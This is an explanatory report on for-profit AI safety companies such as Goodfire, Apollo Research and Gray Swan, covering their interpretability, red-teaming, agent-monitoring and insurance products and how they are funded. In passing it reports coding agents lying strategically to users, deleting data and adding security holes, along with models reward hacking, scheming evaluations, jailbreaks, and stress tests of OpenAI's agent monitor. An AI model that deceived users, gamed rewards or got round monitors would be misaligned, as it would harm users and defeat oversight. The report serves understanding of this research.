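# Commercial AI Safety Research and How It Differs from University and Frontier Lab Work

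## What is a commercial AI safety research company?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. It covers everyday problems, such as a chatbot leaking a customer's data, as well as catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Most organisations that specialise in it are nonprofits, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Universities, governments and the big AI developers also do a good deal of it. Since the early 2020s, a growing number of companies have tried to do it as a business.

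In this report, a safety company is a for-profit organisation, other than a frontier lab, that mainly does research or builds tools meant to make AI systems safer. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the best-known safety companies are Goodfire in San Francisco, which studies what happens inside AI models; Apollo Research, which began in London and tests models for deception; and Gray Swan, which grew out of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and attacks models to find their weak points.

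### The kinds of work

A language model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers adjusted in training. Text passes through it in layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody specified. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts and activity produce its outputs. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes the field's most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, as reverse engineering. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a mix of a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a programming language or a flattering tone.

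A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. They run the model on texts already labelled honest or deceptive and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers, *h*. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. Running the probe on new text adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute *h* anyway. But the probe can learn the wrong property if the labelled examples are poorly chosen. If every deceptive text in the training set was also a role-play, for example, the probe may only detect role-play.

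Evaluations are structured tests, done mostly from the outside, of what a model can do or tends to do. These differ because a model may be able to do something it rarely does. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous research. Apollo concentrates on tendencies, above all scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. In July 2026, Apollo reported testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and comparing it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

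Results like these often appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its testing and risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term "third party assessments" for evaluations that confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence to them. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work within the developer's organization and have access to some of its internal models and records.

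Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The goal is often a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards. In 2026, experts at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this.

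An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as write text, such as running code, editing files and sending messages. Agent monitoring software checks an agent's actions as it works and flags or blocks harmful ones. The monitor may be a second language model that reads the agent's log, a probe, or a list of rules. Red-teamers can attack the monitor too. In October 2026, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

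### Five homes for the research

No part of this work is exclusive to one kind of institution. Goodfire, for example, pursues interpretability with investors' money, while a team under David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which gives scientists remote access to the inner workings of large open models. The NSF, the US government's science funder, granted the university $9 million for it on the grounds that academia had no such facility. The computing power comes from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, whereas a private company would have rented it. A consortium of 63 universities and colleges helps to build the user community, according to NDIF.

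METR relies on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no gifts from frontier lab employees, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the labs it studies. AISI tests leading systems before release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and has put more than £15 million into research grants. Apollo has investors and customers, but it also expects philanthropy to keep funding its governance work and some of its research (Apollo Research, 2026).

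The legal duties also differ. Both labs and safety companies use a legal form called the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Many American companies register in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* allows only shareholders to sue to enforce that balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

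| Home | Owner | Source of money | Main audience | Legal duty | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | The university | Research grants, many of them public | Other researchers | Serve the university's educational purpose; keep to the terms of each grant | National Deep Inference Fabric, Northeastern University |
| Nonprofit | Nobody; a board governs it | Donations, a few contracts | The public, governments and AI companies | Pursue its charitable purpose; pay no profits to private owners | METR |
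| Government institute | The state | Taxes | Ministers and officials | Carry out government policy under ministers | AISI |
| Frontier lab | Shareholders, in OpenAI's case including a nonprofit foundation | Investors and sales of AI models | Its own model developers, customers, regulators | As a PBC, balance profit, affected people and the stated benefit | OpenAI |
| Safety company | Founders, staff and investors | Venture capital, customers, sometimes donations | Paying customers, frontier labs among them | As a PBC, the same balance; otherwise, the interests of the company and its shareholders | Apollo Research |

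Venture capital is money that investors put into a young company in exchange for shares, in rounds called seed, Series A, Series B and so on.

Legal structure separates these organisations less than one might expect, since Apollo's directors and OpenAI's work under the same kind of duty. Funding and audience probably explain more of what researchers do each day. BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety careers and encourages them to start companies, concedes that the need for revenue pushes a company towards what customers want soon. It adds that academics and nonprofits are also under pressure, to publish at prestigious conferences and satisfy grantmakers, and can spend years on the wrong problem without anyone finding out. BlueDot has an interest in the comparison, but its point about grantmakers is fair. University groups have to persuade reviewers and companies have to persuade buyers,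 but success at either doesn't directly measure whether the work makes AI safer.

### Why the boundaries blur

Frontier labs are companies too, and they employ their own safety researchers. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. The tests covered flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, which is close to the work Apollo does as a business. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire.

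Goodfire is hard to classify. It has described itself as a public benefit corporation that works to advance humanity's understanding of AI systems, but it now gives its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI", and its 2026 funding announcement called it an "AI Lab". It counts as a safety company because it does not train the most capable models, but given its mission, it could one day start training them and no longer qualify.

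Nor do companies have a monopoly on products. Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, came from AISI, and Docent, which helps researchers read through the logs of AI agents, came from the nonprofit Transluce. Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, thinks that for-profit companies could have built both. (Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

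People move between universities, frontier labs and commercial safety companies, or work at more than one at once. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded Gray Swan, and sits on OpenAI's board, where he chairs the safety and security committee. OpenAI is one of the labs whose system cards cite Gray Swan's testing. Goodfire's staff includes professors on leave and founding members of the interpretability teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

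Some organisations have changed form. OpenAI announced its own move to a PBC on 28 October 2025, as *The OpenAI governance transition* recounts, and Apollo, until then a nonprofit project, followed in January 2026. Luthien, a small nonprofit that wanted to ship tools for coding agents, said it did the same because grants arrived more slowly than the market moved, the tax authorities had still not ruled on its charitable status, and the start-up programme it had joined admitted only for-profits. AISI, a government institute, lost its host department in 2026, when the government split the responsibilities of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among two other departments and the Cabinet Office.

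A safety research organisation can also grow as a nonprofit. METR separated from its parent organisation in 2023 and stayed a nonprofit. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than the $40 million Gray Swan raised from investors that May.

### Safety companies and security firms

Many more companies work in a neighboring market, selling software that helps businesses control how their staff and AI agents use AI. One of them, WitnessAI in California, raised $58 million in a round led by Sound Ventures, according to the LA Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026), which took its information from the company. Agent monitoring is part of what both WitnessAI and Apollo sell, so customers might have trouble telling from their marketing which company is concerned about losing control of AI.

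The labels "safety" and "security" are little help in identifying a commercial AI safety research company. Verdict's *Virtue AI raises $30m to expand AI safety platform* describes Virtue AI as a start-up focused on AI safety, but its platform handles security and compliance for businesses. It includes automated tests for more than 320 categories of risk, such as privacy leaks and jailbreaks. Apollo, whose stated purpose is to reduce extreme risks, calls its monitoring product an "AI security tool".

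A better way to sort these companies is by the danger their founders set out to address. An ordinary AI security firm protects a business from attackers, careless employees and unreliable software, and it succeeds if its customer has no incidents this year. Apollo's founders set out to address the possibility that the model itself is the adversary, and they study today's models largely to learn about stronger ones.

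Hobbhahn's test is that a product of this second sort should be profitable and meaningfully increase the safety of AGI, with a clear reason to expect the work to carry over to much more capable systems. Some work passes easily. Access controls that keep out human intruders also limit what a misaligned model can reach, and a well-calibrated monitor can be extended to new kinds of failure as they turn up. Other work, such as stopping a model from leaking company secrets, has a large market but a looser connection to extreme risk. Hobbhahn admits that a company can get "pulled sideways" from the core problem towards short-term profit. The test therefore depends partly on a company's intentions, which outsiders cannot see, and on a forecast about future AI that nobody can check yet.

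Gray Swan is a borderline case. Link (2026), writing for the company in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, presents it as a security business and focuses on stolen data and hijacked agents rather than loss of human control. But the company came out of a university safety research team, 11 recent system cards cite its work, and Hobbhahn lists it among companies that build AGI safety products. These are enough reasons to group it with Apollo and Goodfire. The rest of this report is mainly about companies of that kind, and discusses WitnessAI and its many competitors mostly as a contrast.

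### Growth from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 hardly anyone sold AI safety research as such. Conjecture and Aligned AI opened in Britain in 2022, and a larger group, including Goodfire, Gray Swan, Virtue AI and Guide Labs, followed around 2024. Hobbhahn dates the change in incentives to late 2024, when researchers first saw early versions of predicted failures such as scheming and could start experimenting on them. Businesses were also beginning to hand work to AI agents and needed a way to monitor them. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counted about $369 million of share sales by AI safety companies in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in 2026 up to May. New Market Pitch sells market research, and its definition covers any company whose core business is measuring, reducing or governing the risks of AI models, so companies that focus on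 extreme risk received only part of that money. The sector is also small enough for a single deal to change the totals substantially. Goodfire's round of early 2026, announced in PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*, equals about a third of the 2026 figure.

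## What do these companies sell, and who buys it?

Safety companies mostly sell software, but they also have other sources of income. Goodfire hires out its researchers, Gray Swan tests models for frontier labs before release, and the AI Underwriting Company sells certificates and insurance. Their customers include frontier labs, businesses that use AI agents, biology institutes and, occasionally, other safety companies.

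### Interpretability platforms

Goodfire launched its first product, Ember, in December 2024. It gave customers access to a language model and the features that Goodfire's sparse autoencoders had found inside it, such as "conciseness". Developers could see which features were active while the model answered and could turn them up or down, which researchers call steering. In the simplest version, each feature corresponds to a direction *d* in the model's activations, and the software replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h + αd*. A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Steering doesn't require retraining the model, and the customer can undo it by setting *α* to zero.

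Ember's early partners included Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, and Haize Labs and Apollo, two companies that test AI models. Rakuten later used Goodfire's work in a live product. Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discuss this use in the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

Goodfire's later platform, Silico, automates more of the research. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents it as a set of interpretability techniques, a workspace for training and debugging models, and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. A customer gives the agent a research goal, such as finding out why a model made an unexpected prediction. The agent runs its experiments across many computers and returns results the customer can inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. It can train probes and sparse autoencoders,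 alter parts of the model to see which cause a behaviour, and trace a behaviour back to the training data.

Goodfire demonstrated the last of these with models from Ai2, an American nonprofit that publishes its training data and code along with its models. Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had predicted how this training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples and tested targeted fixes. A paying customer would presumably want the same for its own model, and would have to give Goodfire's software access to the training data.

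Goodfire sells Silico, which started as an internal tool, to businesses for $1,000 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Goodfire also offers research engagements, in which its engineers work closely with the customer, and these can easily reach seven figures. The price of a $1 million engagement would cover about eight years of Silico for a team of ten. Silico also includes some of the engineers' knowledge, such as how to manage a cluster of chips and which experiments are worth running.

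Either way, the customer needs access to the model's internals. A business that uses GPT or Claude over the internet sees only the text that comes back, so it can't steer the model or train a probe on it. That limits the market to frontier labs and other organisations that train their own models or run open ones. OpenAI is giving Goodfire some access of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 OpenAI engaged Goodfire as one of four outside assessors for a pilot of embedded assessments, in which Goodfire's researchers are to use their platform to analyse OpenAI's models.

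Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises a cost per intervention about 90 times lower than with a second language model acting as judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. It also says that a model that proposes new materials produced about 30% more viable candidates after Goodfire gave it feedback from the model's own internals. These are a seller's figures for selected projects, and a customer with a different task shouldn't expect to save as much. Goodfire's monitor on Baseten, discussed below, was cheaper than a model-based check by a factor of less than five.

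### Analysis of scientific models

The second use Goodfire sells is scientific discovery, according to its *Customer Stories*. Some AI models learn from DNA sequences or medical measurements instead of text, and can make good predictions for reasons no scientist has worked out. Goodfire looks for the features behind those predictions. If a feature matches something biologists already know, the model has probably learned real biology. A feature that matches nothing known might be a discovery or a quirk of the data, and Goodfire's partner has to test it on new samples or in a laboratory to find out which.

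Goodfire's partners include the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group; the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California; and Prima Mente, which built a model of epigenetic data, which records chemical marks that affect which genes are active. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire identified a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease in Prima Mente's model. Arc was one of Goodfire's earliest collaborators. Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2, Arc's DNA model, according to SVDaily.

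It's less clear who pays for this. Goodfire calls these organisations partners, and its funding announcements don't mention fees. A partner may pay for the work, share in the research, or mainly supply an interesting model and a well-known name. The link to safety is indirect. A hospital wants a diagnostic marker, and Goodfire gets practice at interpreting networks in a field where laboratory tests can check its findings. Interpretations of a language model's features are much harder to check.

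### Red-teaming and runtime protection

Gray Swan has three products. The Arena is a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals attack AI models. It has produced over a million step-by-step records of attempted attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the models behind the other two products. Shade is an AI agent that automatically attacks a customer's models and agents. Customers can run it on each new version of their software, which may reveal weaknesses before release. Cygnal monitors models and agents after release and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's own policies, which could be quite different for a bank and a hospital.

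Much of what Gray Swan sells is therefore a collection of attacks. Its founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. A rival can read their published papers but would have a harder time assembling 15,000 attackers. This approach depends on what people have thought of trying, so Cygnal may do worse against a new kind of attack.

According to Link, Gray Swan had over 20 customers among frontier labs and large businesses in May 2026, and 11 recent system cards cited its work, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Frontier labs mainly buy evidence of how often attackers got through and how they did it. A lab can fix some of the weaknesses and put the results in its system card, though it is paying for a test of its own model. An ordinary business is more likely to want protection. Snowflake, which stores and processes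 data for other companies, has built the kind of protection Cygnal provides into its platform, so its customers can add it where they already build AI applications.

Eleven system cards are good evidence that leading labs find the testing useful. They are weaker evidence of the size of the business, since one lab can publish several cards in a year and a citation doesn't show how much the lab paid. Because there are only a few frontier labs, nearly all new customers will have to be ordinary businesses if Gray Swan is to grow much beyond 20 customers. The company plans to spend part of its new money on selling to them. Link says Cygnal is faster and more accurate than its competitors but gives no figures.

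### Agent monitoring

Apollo Research introduced its monitoring product, Watcher, in February 2026 together with Tailscale, a networking software company. Apollo reported in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that coding agents in ordinary use were lying strategically to their users, deleting data and adding security holes, and that an organisation with hundreds of agents could not have people review every action.

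Watcher has two parts. Watcher Live runs on an engineer's computer alongside a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher compares each action with what the person asked for before the agent takes it. It blocks an unrequested change to a live system and gives a reason, but lets the agent read a file or make a standard edit without interrupting anyone. Watcher Analyze reviews whole sessions, including past ones, for incidents such as an agent sending data where it shouldn't. The customer also gets an audit trail, which matters to a security team that must later explain what happened.

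The customer's security team and its engineers both have to accept the product. Apollo Research says the security team sets the hard limits and engineers configure the rest, because the same command can be dangerous on a live system and normal in a test environment. This arrangement also has a commercial reason. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* argues that people get around security tools that slow them down.

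The default settings draw on Apollo's study of tens of thousands of real coding-agent trajectories and more than 40 kinds of failure. Research and product are closest here, because Apollo can learn how agents fail generally from how they fail at a customer's company. Apollo also studies how to write instructions for monitors that are themselves language models. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes a pilot, reported in July 2026, in which Apollo red-teamed auto mode, Anthropic's system for deciding whether Claude Code's next action should go ahead. Auto mode does much the same job as Watcher and comes from the company that makes the agent, so a customer satisfied with it has less reason to buy Watcher, unless the customer wants an independent check or uses agents from several developers.

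Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* says Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless tool calls (single actions, such as running a command). It adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent, or 1–3% in a cheaper version with slightly lower fidelity. A company that spends $10,000 a month on coding agents would therefore pay an extra $300–500 a month for the full version, excluding any subscription. Watcher has a free version, but businesses have to book a call to get the enterprise version.

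### What a cheap monitor costs to use

Goodfire also sells monitors, which draw on research using probes that detect signals in a model's activations. In September 2026, for example, it published work on reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns its training reward without doing the task properly. Researchers compared a model's activations on simple code examples and found a direction that accompanied cheating. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes built on this kind of signal caught cases missed by a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning. Goodfire considers a second model too slow and expensive to use on everything an agent does.

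In October 2026 Goodfire released a monitor on Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Checking 1,500 sessions with the monitor reportedly cost $51, compared with $233 for a model-based check. The monitor caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of safe ones.

Suppose a customer runs 100,000 sessions and 1 in 1,000 is bad. The monitor catches 94 of the 100 bad sessions, but it also flags 8.7% of the 99,900 safe ones, or about 8,700. The customer gets roughly 8,800 alarms, of which about 1% are real. That share depends heavily on how common bad sessions are, so it can be low even when the monitor catches 94% of them.

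| Bad sessions per 100,000 | Bad sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | about 8,700 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 940 | about 8,600 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | about 7,800 | 55% |
| 50,000 | 47,000 | about 4,400 | 92% |

The last row is realistic. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs when it tested three leading open models on three common benchmarks for agents. If a monitor had the same accuracy on those runs, nearly all its alarms would be correct. A developer watching for cheating during training could therefore be a much better customer for such a monitor than a bank looking for rare sabotage.

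The monitor's price of 3.4 cents per session matters little to the bank compared with the work of checking its alarms. Running it on 100,000 sessions costs $3,400, but if a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the 8,800 alarms take more than 700 hours, or nearly eight hours for every bad session found. Blocking flagged sessions automatically would avoid this work, but it would also stop about one in every eleven or twelve legitimate sessions, which few businesses would accept.

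The bank could more sensibly use the cheap monitor as a filter and send only the flagged sessions to the model-based check. At 15.5 cents per session, the second check would cost about $1,400, bringing the total to $4,800. That is about two thirds less than the $15,500 it would cost to run the model-based check on everything. Staff would see only the sessions that both checks found suspicious. However, the six bad sessions that the first monitor missed would still go through, and the second check would wrongly clear some of the other bad sessions.

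The bank could also set a higher threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but lets more bad sessions through. For half of its alarms to be real without missing any more bad sessions, it would need a monitor that flagged about 0.09% of safe sessions instead of 8.7%. So a buyer should test a monitor on its own traffic before relying on it, and should know roughly how often its agents misbehave. Many buyers won't know this rate, because measuring it is one reason to buy a monitor.

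Watcher's false alarm rate of under 1% isn't directly comparable to the 8.7% Baseten figure, because Apollo counts single tool calls and the Baseten figure counts whole sessions. If Watcher's rate were exactly 1% and errors were independent, a session with nine harmless calls would have an 8.6% chance (1 − 0.99⁹) of at least one false alarm, and a session with 100 would have a 63% chance. Watcher's true rate may be well below 1%, and its errors are probably not independent, so this calculation doesn't show which product is better. A false alarm may also be less disruptive in Watcher, where an engineer already at the keyboard can read the explanation and approve the action.

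### Standards and insurance

The AI Underwriting Company sells a way for businesses to trust AI agents they didn't build. It publishes a standard, AIUC-1, with requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. A company that makes agents pays for an audit against the standard, which includes technical tests of the agent. A company that passes gets a certificate to show its customers and can buy insurance against certain losses the agent might cause. Although the agent's maker pays, the product is aimed at the maker's customers, whose lawyers and security staff might otherwise block the purchase.

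The research behind the insurance is largely the kind of red-teaming and evaluation that other safety companies do, but an insurer has a financial interest in judging the risk accurately. It has to pay claims if it passes a dangerous agent, while an evaluator that makes the same mistake may only lose some reputation. This gives the insurer a reason to demand better safeguards or charge careless companies more.

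Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but there is no comparable history for AI agents, which change every few months. Many agents also run on the same few models, so a single flaw could produce claims from many customers at once. An insurer also can't meaningfully cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Insurance could still encourage better monitoring and access controls, which might also help against extreme risk, but the premium would reflect ordinary losses such as a leaked database or a wrong refund.

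### Revenue

Goodfire, Gray Swan, Apollo and the AI Underwriting Company are private, and none has disclosed its revenue. They have published a few prices and customer counts, but an outsider can use these only to work out how much they would need to sell. For example, a thousand Silico seats would bring Goodfire $12 million a year, about 1% of its $1.25 billion valuation. A dozen engagements at $1 million each would bring the same amount, so Goodfire may depend more on a few large customers than on seats sold at its published price.

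It is even harder to estimate revenue from Gray Swan's "over 20 customers", because a frontier lab with a testing contract and a small company with a Cygnal subscription each count as one. Apollo hasn't published an enterprise price for Watcher or the number of paying customers, and people who use the free version bring in no subscription income.

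## Who funds the research, and what do the funders expect?

Safety companies rarely disclose what their customers pay, but they usually announce how much they raise from investors. Nonprofits and university groups depend mainly on grants from philanthropists or governments, and frontier lab researchers depend on their employer's budget.

| Source | Who decides | Time to a decision | What the researchers owe | If the research fails |
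|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Partners at investment firms | Weeks to months | Growth that makes the shares worth more | The company changes its product, sells itself or closes; investors lose money |
| Philanthropic grant | The funder's staff or advisers | Days for some small grants, months for most large ones | The agreed work and a report on it | The money is gone; a renewal is less likely |
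| Public research grant | Officials, usually with advice from other scientists | Often six months or more | The agreed work, regular reports and proper accounts | Much the same, and a negative result can still meet the terms |
| Frontier lab's own budget | The lab's executives and research managers | As little as a few days | Methods and tests the lab can use on its models | Managers move the staff and computing power elsewhere |

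### How funders decide

Venture investors seldom ask for particular experiments. They buy shares and profit only if someone later pays more for them, in a takeover or on the stock market. Until then, the company has to make enough progress to raise its next round, preferably at a higher share price.

Philanthropic funders usually want a plan. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest donor in the field, issued a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those invited to continue sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. The funder aimed to decide within about two months, so a researcher could have an answer in roughly three months overall. But according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of donors,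 Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications, so it probably helps to be known there already.

Other donors work at different speeds. Manifund, an online platform where individual "regrantors" each decide what to fund, can pay within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November.

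Public agencies tend to be slow because they ask other scientists to review proposals. The NSF aims to answer most applicants within six months. Governments can also commit much more money than a normal research grant provides. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit whose research builds on the work of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

A frontier lab can move fastest because it already employs the researchers and controls the chips, but it can withdraw its support just as fast. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history based on a dataset of events and funding, recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever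 and Jan Leike, left. The programme ended after ten months, although nobody had shown that its research didn't work.

Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026) that a start-up that can't find customers goes bankrupt, and others can learn from it. This is an advantage over grant-funded work, which can fail unnoticed, but bankruptcy only shows that customers didn't buy the product. A company with a good test for scheming could close because nobody wanted to pay for it yet, and a company could sell a poor monitor for years if buyers couldn't tell it was poor.

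### Goodfire's three rounds

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 in a seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. It planned to spend the money on hiring engineers and researchers and improving its core technology. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures.

Menlo Ventures backed Goodfire more for its team and the expected spread of AI than for its sales. Menlo's *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) predicts that AI models will be everywhere and that people won't be comfortable letting black boxes govern their lives. It also emphasises the team. Chief executive Eric Ho had built an earlier company to more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, and several of the researchers had helped found the field. A grantmaker might have backed Goodfire for similar reasons, but wouldn't have needed to believe that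 interpretability would become a large business.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. It had then raised a total of $207 million in 18 months. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes plans for its platform, new ways to train models, scientific discovery and basic research. Investors were therefore willing to fund some research without an obvious product, at least at a company that also had things to sell.

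The investors probably don't all want the same thing. Juniper Ventures, which joined the first and third of these rounds, looks for companies that make AI "safe, secure and beneficial for humanity", according to *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a directory on LessWrong. Such a fund may accept a lower return for more safety. But general venture investors led Goodfire's rounds, and a lead investor usually has the most say over price and terms.

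### What a tenfold return would require

The investors who put $150 million into Goodfire in February 2026 own 12% of the company if its $1.25 billion valuation includes their money, as is usual, or about 10.7% ($150 million of $1.4 billion) if it doesn't. For a tenfold return, a 12% stake must be worth $1.5 billion, so the whole company must be worth $12.5 billion.

Goodfire will probably sell more shares before then, which will reduce the percentage that existing investors own. If it sold 10% of the company in each of two more funding rounds, the 12% stake would shrink to 12% × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 9.7%, and the company would have to be worth about $15.4 billion.

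The tenfold return is only an illustration, since Goodfire's investors haven't published a target. But venture funds need some very large successes to make up for their failures. Suppose a fund invests equal amounts in ten companies. If seven return nothing and two return only the original money, the last has to return ten times what the fund invested in it just for the fund to gain 20% overall.

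If investors valued Goodfire at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need $1.25 billion in revenue a year to be worth $12.5 billion. That is about 104,000 seats of Silico at the published price of $12,000 per seat per year, or 1,250 research engagements a year at $1 million each. Investors may value very fast-growing companies at a higher multiple, but even at 20 times revenue, Goodfire would need about 52,000 seats or 625 engagements a year.

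AI safety researchers can't provide a market of that size. The eleven funders in the *Bulletin* gave away about $550 million in 2025, so Goodfire would fall short of $1.25 billion even if all of it had gone to Silico. It would have to sell to a large share of the organisations that train or adapt AI models for any purpose, or win very large contracts from a few frontier labs. Most of those customers will want models that make fewer mistakes, cost less to run or find a new drug. Goodfire can do safety research with the same tools, and it has used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements). That is useful to almost anyone, but Goodfire would have more trouble justifying years of work on a danger that no customer has encountered yet.

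A takeover could reward the investors sooner. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* that OpenAI discussed buying the startup for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation.

A company that raises less money can give its investors the same multiple from a much smaller market. Sequent, a London start-up that uses AI to prove mathematically that software obeys its safety rules, raised $2.2 million in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*). If its investors received, say, 15% of the company, a tenfold return would require Sequent to be worth about $147 million. It had one paying customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Curve, and could perhaps reach that value by serving a few specialised industries. Founders who want to work on a narrow safety problem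 therefore have a reason to raise less than investors offer.

### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Frontier labs can also fund outside research by buying shares in a supplier. Anthropic joined Goodfire's 2025 funding round, its first direct investment in another company. Anthropic invested $1 million, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site citing The Information's reporting. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into systems people can understand and steer.

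Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire was 2% of the round and bought a much smaller share of the company, so it can't have given Anthropic much control. Anthropic has its own interpretability researchers, and the investment was a cheap way to support another group trying different methods. Goodfire gained public approval from one of the labs best placed to judge its work, which may have been worth more to it than the money.

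The connection goes beyond the $1 million. Menlo and Anthropic jointly run a start-up fund called the Anthology Fund, and Menlo first invested in Goodfire through it in the seed round. When Menlo led the 2025 round, its partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board. One of Goodfire's directors therefore works for a firm with close ties to Anthropic, while Goodfire wants Anthropic's rivals as customers and might want Anthropic as one too. OpenAI still brought in Goodfire for its embedded assessments in November 2026.

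### How large are grants?

Most grants are far smaller than Goodfire's later rounds. The *Bulletin* gives the amount and number of grants in 2025 for four funders, which is enough to calculate an average.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Number of grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | about $1.8 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | about $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | about $370,000 |
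| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | about $26,000 |

Goodfire's $150 million equals about 85 average grants from Coefficient or 400 from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly funds academic research. Schmidt Sciences offered larger grants in its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. Even the largest of these grants would be a small venture round for Goodfire, but it could support a university group for years.

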